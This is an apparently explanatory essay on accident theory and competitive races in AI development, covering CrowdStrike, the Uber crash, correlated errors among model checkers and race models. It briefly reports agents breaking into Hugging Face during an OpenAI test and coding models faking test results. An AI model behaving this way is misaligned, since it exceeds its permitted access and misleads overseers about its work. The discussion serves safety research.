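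Dulac and colleagues accept this argument about backups but reject Perrow's conclusion that nobody should build a complex, tightly coupled system whose failure would be catastrophic. They consider backups one of the least effective safety measures. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or separate the parts so that one can fail alone. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. Perrow also recommended building systems from separate modules, and wanted to abandon dangerous systems that could not be divided this way. Both sides therefore favour looser coupling, and differ mainly over how often engineers can achieve it.

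### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends customers' machines small files that describe new methods of attack. In February 2024 it introduced a new type of file that could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the software on customers' machines mistakenly supplied only 20.

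CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed for months that the 21st item in a list was missing. All the test files, and the first files sent to customers, accepted any value for that item, so the software never looked for it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value there. A checking program approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 items. When customers' machines tried to read the missing item, the software had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, and the machines crashed.

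CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That was long enough to crash about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's count, reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

Repairs took much longer than the damage, because withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had crashed and kept restarting. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the crash. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how much of the damage people had repaired.

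The case fits Perrow's theory in most respects. Several small mistakes combined, the fault spread faster than anyone could react, and the product that caused it was a safety measure. But CrowdStrike had skipped the ordinary precaution of releasing the file in stages, so this was probably not a normal accident in his strict sense. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them, though this means some machines get protection against new attacks later.

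### Where AI deployments are tightly coupled

AI companies can also change a product for all its users at once. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If a company replaces the model behind its chatbot overnight, a new fault can reach most of its users the next day. But the company can switch everyone back to the old model, which is easier than repairing millions of crashed computers. A person who reads a chatbot's answer can usually ignore it or check it elsewhere, so the coupling between a bad answer and any harm is often loose, even though the coupling between the company and its users is tight.

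Many products also depend on the same few models. A hospital's note-taking program and a bank's customer service chatbot may come from different companies that rent the same model. If an update made that model confuse days with months in dates, both products would start making the same mistake in the same week, and so might the hospital's backup product.

Suppose 100 products each run on their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of a severe fault in any year. On average, one product fails each year, and more than five fail in fewer than one year in 1,000. If all 100 share one model with the same 1% chance, the average is still one failure a year, but all 100 products fail together in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. A hospital whose software fails can send patients to its neighbours, unless their software has failed too.

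Sharing a model also has advantages, since engineers can study one model more closely than a hundred, and a single repair fixes every product that uses it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this as a general trade-off in Perrow's theory, in which centralising a system makes it less complex but more tightly coupled.

Agents give people much less time than chatbots do to catch a mistake before it causes harm. A person who needs 30 seconds to check an action can check 960 in an eight-hour day. An agent that acts once a second takes 960 actions in 16 minutes. People can review a sample or read the record afterwards, but by then the agent may have sent payments or deleted files.

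Complexity also increases when agents act on each other. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent misreads a stock report and orders ten times too much flour. The supplier's pricing agent detects a surge in demand and raises its prices, so other shops' agents buy early to avoid further increases. Each agent after the first responds sensibly to what it observes, but together they create a shortage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face influenced one another in ways OpenAI had not planned. Their test was unusual, however, so it is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary businesses would set off such a chain.

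*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2018 argument by Maas that AI systems are prone to normal accidents, partly because they are opaque and interact quickly. It suggests keeping AI out of some important functions and limiting how fast or independently it can act. These measures make most sense for agents with access to live systems, which have both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. They are probably unnecessary for a chatbot that only drafts letters.

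### When checkers share blind spots

A company may try to catch faults by having several models check each other's work. Suppose each of three checkers misses 5% of faults. If they miss faults independently, the chance that all three miss the same one is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

If three checkers each miss 5% of faults, and their misses are independent, 125 out of a million faults would get through all three. But if all three miss the same 5%, 50,000 get through. The other two checkers then add expense, and perhaps false confidence, without catching any more faults.

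Real checkers probably fall in between. Suppose no checker can detect 2% of faults, and each checker independently misses about 3% of the rest, so that each still misses about 5% overall. Together, three checkers would miss about 2% of faults, which is 160 times as many as if all their misses were independent. Adding more checkers of the same kind would not reduce this below 2%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

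| | Leaderboard run by Stanford | Leaderboard run by Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but a second model may also become less useful for catching the ones that remain.

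These figures show how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For the three checkers, it also matters how often models go wrong on the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 failed the same 160. If each model had failed half the questions independently of the others, all 37 would have failed the same question about once in 137 billion. But some questions are harder than others, for people as well as models, and in some cases the models agreed because the test itself was flawed, so shared weaknesses don't explain all of the measured similarity.

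Asking several models to vote doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The 15 included weaker models, which makes the comparison a little unfair to voting. Still, if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

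Shared errors also affect safety measurements, since developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was particularly strong for models from the judge's own company.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poorly qualified, so not all of the difference is due to error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere if the other employers' models tend to make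 the same mistake.

### Why a human supervisor is a weak last defence

People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Automation bias leads them to trust its output too readily, and their attention drifts over time. Putting a person at the end of the chain is therefore a weaker safeguard against shared blind spots than it seems, even though a person is likely to make different mistakes from a model.

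The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, calls this drift automation complacency. The research it reviewed found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. If an agent makes one serious error in 10,000 actions and a clerk approves 200 actions a day, the clerk will see an error about once every ten weeks of work. On the days in between, checking will seem like a waste of time.

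People may also lose skills they no longer practise. A doctor who has let software read routine scans for years may be slower to recognise an unusual one, which is the kind the software is most likely to get wrong. Regular practice without the software would help, but it would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a fatal crash that involved an inattentive operator and too little time to react. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with one operator in the driver's seat.

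| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, then holds back from braking for one second | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
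| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The software could not predict the woman's path because it discarded her previous positions whenever it changed its classification. It also did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. When it recognised the danger, the car was 1.2 seconds from hitting her and needed about 2.1 seconds to stop with full braking. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before braking to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency. No alarm sounded when the pause began. When it ended, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could avoid the collision entirely.

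The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. For example, supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the camera pointed at the operator.

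Uber had removed other protections too. Its system switched off the Volvo's own emergency brakes because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its brakes avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the car, after a new tablet made it easier for one person to record problems. Uber had a reason for each decision, but together they left the job of preventing a crash almost entirely to one person doing monotonous work, who had already travelled the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

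According to the NTSB report, the car's sensors detected the victim early, but its software did not correctly identify her. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had held that the car saw her early enough to brake, and they blamed competitive pressure for the disabled brake. Uber told investigators that it disabled the brake because of false alarms and radar interference. Competitive pressure may still have contributed, but the crash is better evidence about weak supervision than about competition.

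Uber's later changes suggest that it could have avoided much of the danger at modest cost. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, brought back the second operator, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. A human supervisor with this kind of support can be a good defence, especially if they have time to think and can undo a mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises many approaches to AI safety for leaving responsibility with front-line developers or consumers, who often have neither the support nor the time.

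### Organisations that rarely fail

A rival group of researchers challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying dangerous organisations with good safety records. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, examined flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. Other studies covered nuclear plants, the power grid and air traffic control. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits that these researchers found:

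- They study near misses as well as accidents, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
- They hire people with varied expertise and have them challenge each other's explanations.
- They keep a small group of people constantly aware of what the system is doing and whether its known inputs explain this.
- They practise improvising together so that they can handle surprises.
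- They let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and leave decisions to whoever has the relevant expertise.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that these studies refute Perrow, because the organisations were less complex and more loosely coupled than they seemed. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Carrier crews can delay or divert an aircraft, and they know nearly everything about their equipment, which changes slowly. Carriers also do not have an especially low accident rate for landings. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research looked only at parts of organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations.

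If this criticism is right, the five habits work best on a technology that people already understand. AI developers are closer to the builders of the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 critical components and flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. AI developers can still adopt most of the habits, and have adopted some.

AI companies study their failures, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in, but reliable organisations also look for problems when nothing seems to have gone wrong. AI companies invite challenge by using red teams, but on a well-run aircraft carrier, a warning like the one OpenAI's expert testers gave before the GPT-4o update could have stopped operations. OpenAI later promised to let such concerns block a launch, which brings it closer to the last of the five habits.

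In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Such plans are useful, but Dulac and colleagues note that organisations often declare safety their top priority and then put other goals first under pressure.

Developers find it hardest to meet the condition of knowing what the system is doing and why, because their ability to inspect it is limited. They can more easily practice handling surprises. For example, a company that hosts its model can rehearse switching back to an older version, though switching back won't reverse what agents have already done.

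Customers vary even more. A hospital or an airline already holds drills and collects reports of near misses, and can extend these practices to its AI products. A small firm that rents a model cannot inspect it and may never hear about another customer's near miss. Dietterich argues that nobody should use AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. He gives the example of the South Wales police, whose face recognition system found 234 wanted people at 15 public events but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff at such an event could check each alarm carefully, but an officer with a body camera could not do so while confronting a possibly armed suspect.

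Even a reliable organisation needs to be able to stop when conditions are dangerous. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, so safety rarely conflicts with its mission. In war, as Dulac and colleagues point out, the crew also has to act quickly and may have to accept more danger. An AI developer whose rivals are about to release their own models is closer to the wartime crew than a developer that can postpone a release without losing much.

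## How a race rewards carelessness: the basic models

Two developers who would both prefer to be careful can still rush, because each could lose customers to the other by waiting. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this happens.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are racing to build the same product. The winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. Each firm can be careful or fast. A careful winner's product has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner's has a 20% chance. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, and firms that use the same method each win half the time. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each firm a further L, whichever firm caused it. The numbers are invented, and L starts at 100.

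If both firms are careful, each has a 50% × 95% = 47.5% chance of winning without a disaster, which is worth 47.5. The 5% chance of a disaster subtracts 5, leaving 42.5. A firm that speeds against a careful rival has an 80% × 80% = 64% chance of winning without a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then 17%, with 16 points from the fast firm's product (80% × 20%) and 1 point from its rival's (20% × 5%). Speeding is therefore worth 64 − 17 = 47. The same steps give the other two rows of the table.

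| Firm | Rival | Chance of the prize | Chance of disaster | Firm's payoff if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5% | 5% | 42.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 64% | 17% | 47 |
| Careful | Fast | 19% | 17% | 2 |
| Fast | Fast | 40% | 20% | 20 |

A firm gets more by speeding, whether its rival is careful (47 rather than 42.5) or also speeds (20 rather than 2). So both firms speed. Each gets 20 instead of the 42.5 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of a disaster rises from 5% to 20%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It is called a race to the bottom when competitors reach this outcome step by step, each cutting its safety effort because the others have.

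### When care can hold

A larger loss changes the game. A firm's payoff is 100 times its chance of the prize, minus L times the chance of a disaster. Care is the better reply to a careful rival if

47.5 − 0.05L > 64 − 0.17L,

which means L > 137.5. Care is the better reply to a fast rival if

19 − 0.17L > 40 − 0.20L,

which means L > 700. The second threshold is much higher because a careful firm usually loses to a fast one, so its care only reduces the chance of a disaster from 20% to 17%.

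If L is between 137.5 and 700, each firm wants to be careful if the other is careful and fast if the other is fast. This is an assurance game. At L = 200, each firm gets 37.5 if both are careful and nothing if both are fast, but two firms that are already speeding can keep speeding because the first to slow down would expect to lose 15. Convincing each other that they will be careful may be enough to get both firms to slow down, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a promise to be careful is worthless unless something changes the payoffs.

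Which game the firms are in depends on L, the part of the loss that each firm expects to bear itself. If a disaster would cost society 2,000 and each firm would bear 5% of that, L is 100 and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would bear 10%, L is 200 and they are in an assurance game.

One firm's optimism about the risk can also lead both firms to speed. Suppose L is 200, but one firm thinks a fast winner has only a 10% chance of causing a disaster. It values speeding against a careful rival at 54 and mutual care at only 37.5, so it would speed against a careful rival, and it would also speed against a fast one. The other firm knows the true risk, but once it expects its rival to speed, it does better by speeding too. Because nobody can yet measure the risk of a serious AI failure well, at least one developer is likely to be too optimistic.

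Writers disagree about which game the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) resembles. AGI means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts the AGI race with the nuclear arms race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out payoffs under which racing makes sense only if the opponent also races. It warns that a country that starts racing may cause its opponent to start, making the belief in a race self-fulfilling.

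### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers can choose any degree of care, and some are more capable than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) includes both features in its model, which later work has often built on.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

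A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A profitable prize can create enmity in this sense even without hatred. Rescaling the payoffs of the two-firm game to this scale gives e = 100/(100 + L). So L = 100 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, and firms that would lose only the prize in a disaster (L = 0) have an enmity of 1.

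Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

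s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the greatest risks. Participants who fell behind behaved in a similar way in a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Writing k for en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

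1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below zero, which is impossible. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and at maximum enmity it would prefer even that slim chance of success to losing. The chance of disaster is

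1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e, and (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) − μ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 otherwise.

The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when μ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, having more teams can be safer. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

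Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. Once capabilities are public, two close rivals know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. At μ = 10, with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7% if both capabilities are public. But public knowledge can also be safer. At μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. This matters for AI because companies publish benchmark scores with each new model, so they have a fair idea of which rivals are close.

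*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model by adding luck, so the team with the highest score doesn't always win. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by less, and teams are more careful. Publishing everyone's capabilities then makes the race safer than keeping them private, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Publishing remains more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

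Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race, but it is weak evidence about safety, since building more missiles is different from building them carelessly.

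### Why companies may spend too little on safety

Most industries do not race to the bottom on safety, even when being first is profitable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give drug companies as an example in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They think drug companies most likely avoid such a race because customers, courts and regulators penalize them for unsafe products, which keeps safety from falling below a minimum level.

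They suspect that this floor is lower for AI, partly because a model's safety is hard to judge and outsiders may bear much of the harm. A company can also move abroad to escape a national rule. It can't pay more than it owns, so a company worth 100 may treat a disaster costing 10,000 as if it cost 100. How far liability and reputation make up for this in real markets is a separate empirical question.

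Competition can reduce safety further. Askell and colleagues point out that competing companies often end up with an outcome none of them wanted, as in a price war, and that customers may benefit from it. But when companies compete by cutting back on safety, both they and the public can end up worse off.

They also give a rule for when a company should cooperate, which here means being careful. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival's being careful. It should be careful if

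p × (payoff from mutual care) + (1 − p) × (payoff from care against a fast rival)

is greater than

p × (payoff from speed against a careful rival) + (1 − p) × (payoff from mutual speed).

In the two-firm game with L = 200, the rule becomes 37.5p − 15(1 − p) > 30p, so a firm must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful before it chooses care itself. Under this rule, five changes encourage care: more trust, a larger reward when both firms are careful, a smaller loss for a careful firm whose rival is fast, a smaller gain for a fast firm whose rival is careful, and a worse result when both are fast. For example, if a government contract worth 10 went to any firm that stayed careful against a fast rival, the trust needed would fall from 67% to 40%.

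Companies also compete more than once, which gives them more reason to be careful. Suppose that two firms play the original prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with L = 100, and that each is careful until the other speeds, then speeds in every later round. Speeding first raises a firm's payoff by 4.5 in that round but lowers it by 22.5 in each later round. Care is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is always more than one in six. This requires each firm to see what the other did, which is difficult when safety work happens in private. Repetition also doesn't help if one round settles everything. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once.

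They assume that companies care only about profit, though they consider this an implausible worst case. People who run and work for AI companies often want to avoid harm for its own sake. In the two-firm game, this has the same effect as raising L, but it may not be enough if the rival cares less about avoiding harm.

### When cutting corners spreads

Companies may imitate successful competitors instead of calculating the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that do this. Developers race each other in pairs over multiple rounds for a large prize, earning a little in each round. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

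When the prize is close, it matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless developers then reach the prize sooner and earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time, so developers as a group do better with care only if the risk of a setback from carelessness is above 33% (1 − 1/1.5).

Care spreads by imitation only if the risk of a setback is much higher. Suppose half of a developer's rivals are careful and half are careless. A careful developer shares the prize with a careful rival and loses it to a careless one. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and shares it with a careless one, so if it avoids a setback, it wins three times as much on average. It also wins 1.5 times as fast, so it gains 4.5 times as much in the same period. Care therefore spreads only if the risk of a setback is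 more than 1 − 1/4.5, or about 78%.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though developers would earn more if everyone were careful. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. In races between five teams, the zone runs from 33% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include someone careless, who then wins. Developers are careful without regulation when the risk is above the zone. If the risk is below it, enforcing care reduces welfare, by their measure, because it slows everyone down to avoid a risk worth taking.

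That measure counts only developers' earnings. By that measure, a 30% chance of a disaster is acceptable even if the disaster would hurt thousands of other people. Han and colleagues also examined disasters that hurt other developers in the race, and found that this made little difference when the prize was close. They did not examine disasters that hurt the public. Their warning about needless regulation makes sense for failures that mainly cost the developer money. If outsiders would suffer too, care could be better for everyone at risks far below 33%.

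When the prize is distant, the income from each round matters more, and a developer has time to respond to a careless rival by becoming careless itself. Han and colleagues find that care then persists much more easily, sometimes even where developers would earn more by taking risks, so they suggest that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking. With a market worth 4 a round, a safety cost of 1 and no monitoring, care persists despite earning less if the risk of a setback is between 25% and 50%. However, their payoff table omits the risk of a setback for a developer that turns careless in response to its rival. Including that risk would remove the result in this example. The broader finding that a distant prize favours care does not depend on the omission.

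### How much depends on the assumptions

The two-firm game gives everything to the winner. Suppose instead that the winner earns 60 and the loser 40, as long as there is no disaster. Speeding against a careful rival is then worth 46 before subtracting any losses from a disaster, less than the 47.5 from mutual care. Two careful firms would have no reason to speed even if L were zero, and care would be best whatever the rival did once L exceeded 100, rather than 700. Today's AI market looks closer to this split than to winner-takes-all, since several companies sell AI models of similar ability. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, because latecomers can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line, though firms in an endless race would still have some reason to hurry. Newer models of the race,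 such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms change their speed along the way.

For a race to reward carelessness, care must also slow a firm down. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 60% of the time instead of 80%, care would be each firm's best choice in the two-firm game at L = 100, whatever its rival did. Some safety work, such as training a coding model not to fake its test results, causes little delay because it also improves the product. Months of testing for rare dangers are more likely to slow a firm down.

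A third assumption is that the disaster harms everyone equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume this too. If only the firm that caused the disaster had to bear L, being careful would always be the best choice when L was above 233, rather than above 700, because a careful firm would lose little from its rival's mistakes. The assumption seems reasonable for a global catastrophe or a scandal that leads governments to restrict the whole industry, but a faulty product often harms its maker most.

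Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, the losers release their models as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes the race more dangerous. Each team's safety work then partly protects its rival, so each team leaves more of that work to the other. When no team knows its own capability or its rival's, and enmity is at its maximum, teams choose half as much safety if the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk as they do if only the winner contributes. The exception is a race in which teams would choose full safety if only the winner contributed.

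Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter anyone from racing to AGI. If a rival will deploy its system anyway, and the risk is the same whoever goes first, then the loss is the same under every option and doesn't affect the decision. Tan also summarises a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which seems to conflict with this because it found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control of AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

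The two results are compatible because Abraham and colleagues consider rivals that have not yet begun to race, while Tan considers rivals that already have. In the two-firm game, speeding against a careful rival adds 12 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so a moderately large L is enough to deter a firm from speeding. Slowing down against a fast rival removes only 3 points, and if it removed none, as Tan assumes, no loss would be large enough to make a firm slow down alone. A fear of disaster strong enough to keep two firms from starting a race may therefore be far too weak to make either of them slow down once they are racing.

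## What makes a race more or less dangerous: recent models and an experiment

The basic race models explain why rivals may move too fast, but not by how much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between companies that race and companies under a common rule. Its numbers describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but the model helps show which features of a race matter most.

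### What each company chooses

In Gan's model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. They spend another 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that slows down has more chips for the later stages. If it cuts the share it spends on capabilities from 50% to 25%, the race takes 22 months instead of 18.

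Throughout the race there is some risk of a catastrophe, which Gan takes to be a loss of control over AI. The hazard, or risk per month, is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using models of the current capability for a month, and k × speed is the danger of training stronger models that nobody yet understands. Both h and k rise as models become more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazards by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

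Delay gives researchers more time to learn before each new stage, but it also prolongs exposure to danger at each stage. If the companies all spend 50% on research, another month of delay lowers H by about 0.11 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through extra exposure, for a net reduction of 0.083.

### Two reasons to hurry

A company that delays alone gets only a third of that benefit, because its two rivals create as much danger as before. The rivals also face less danger without giving anything up. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

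The companies also hurry because one of them will win a prize worth half of the industry's eventual value. They share the other half equally. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, or 2.5 over a full year. If one of three otherwise level companies arrives a month earlier, its chance of winning rises from 33% to 35%, which is worth about 2.5% of its expected earnings. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%.

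Together, these gains are worth 2.75%, so a company slows down only if its own delay lowers H by at least 0.0275. Since it gets a third of the benefit of a general delay, a month of general delay would have to lower H by at least 0.0825. With N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a contest strength κ (0.075 here) and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

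Under a common rule, all the companies slow down together, so none loses ground. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers H by more than r, which is only 0.0025.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They count the whole hazard but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
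| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that Gan calculates is close to a ban on capability research. The companies still finish in under six years, but only because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time. Governments seem unlikely to enforce such a rule for that long, so the version with at most a year of delay may be a better guide to what a rule could achieve. Both versions maximise the companies' joint earnings without counting the public's gains or losses.

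The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count the whole hazard, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the difference. The order matters because the contest and each company's neglect of part of the hazard multiply each other's effects. A company that gets only a third of the benefit of caution will give up an advantage, including a better chance at the prize, only if the total benefit is three times what it would require if it got all of it. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders, but this falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%.

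### Where the numbers come from, and where they fail

The three companies, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on research, and sets the contest strength to produce that figure. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and the results in the other rows depend on it.

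If the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no contest strength produces a race in which the companies spend 50% on research. Each month of exposure is then so dangerous that delaying helps less, and a company whose rivals spend 50% does better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can. If Gan keeps the original contest strength, the companies still race, spending the maximum of 95% on research when the full-speed race takes 9 or 12 months.

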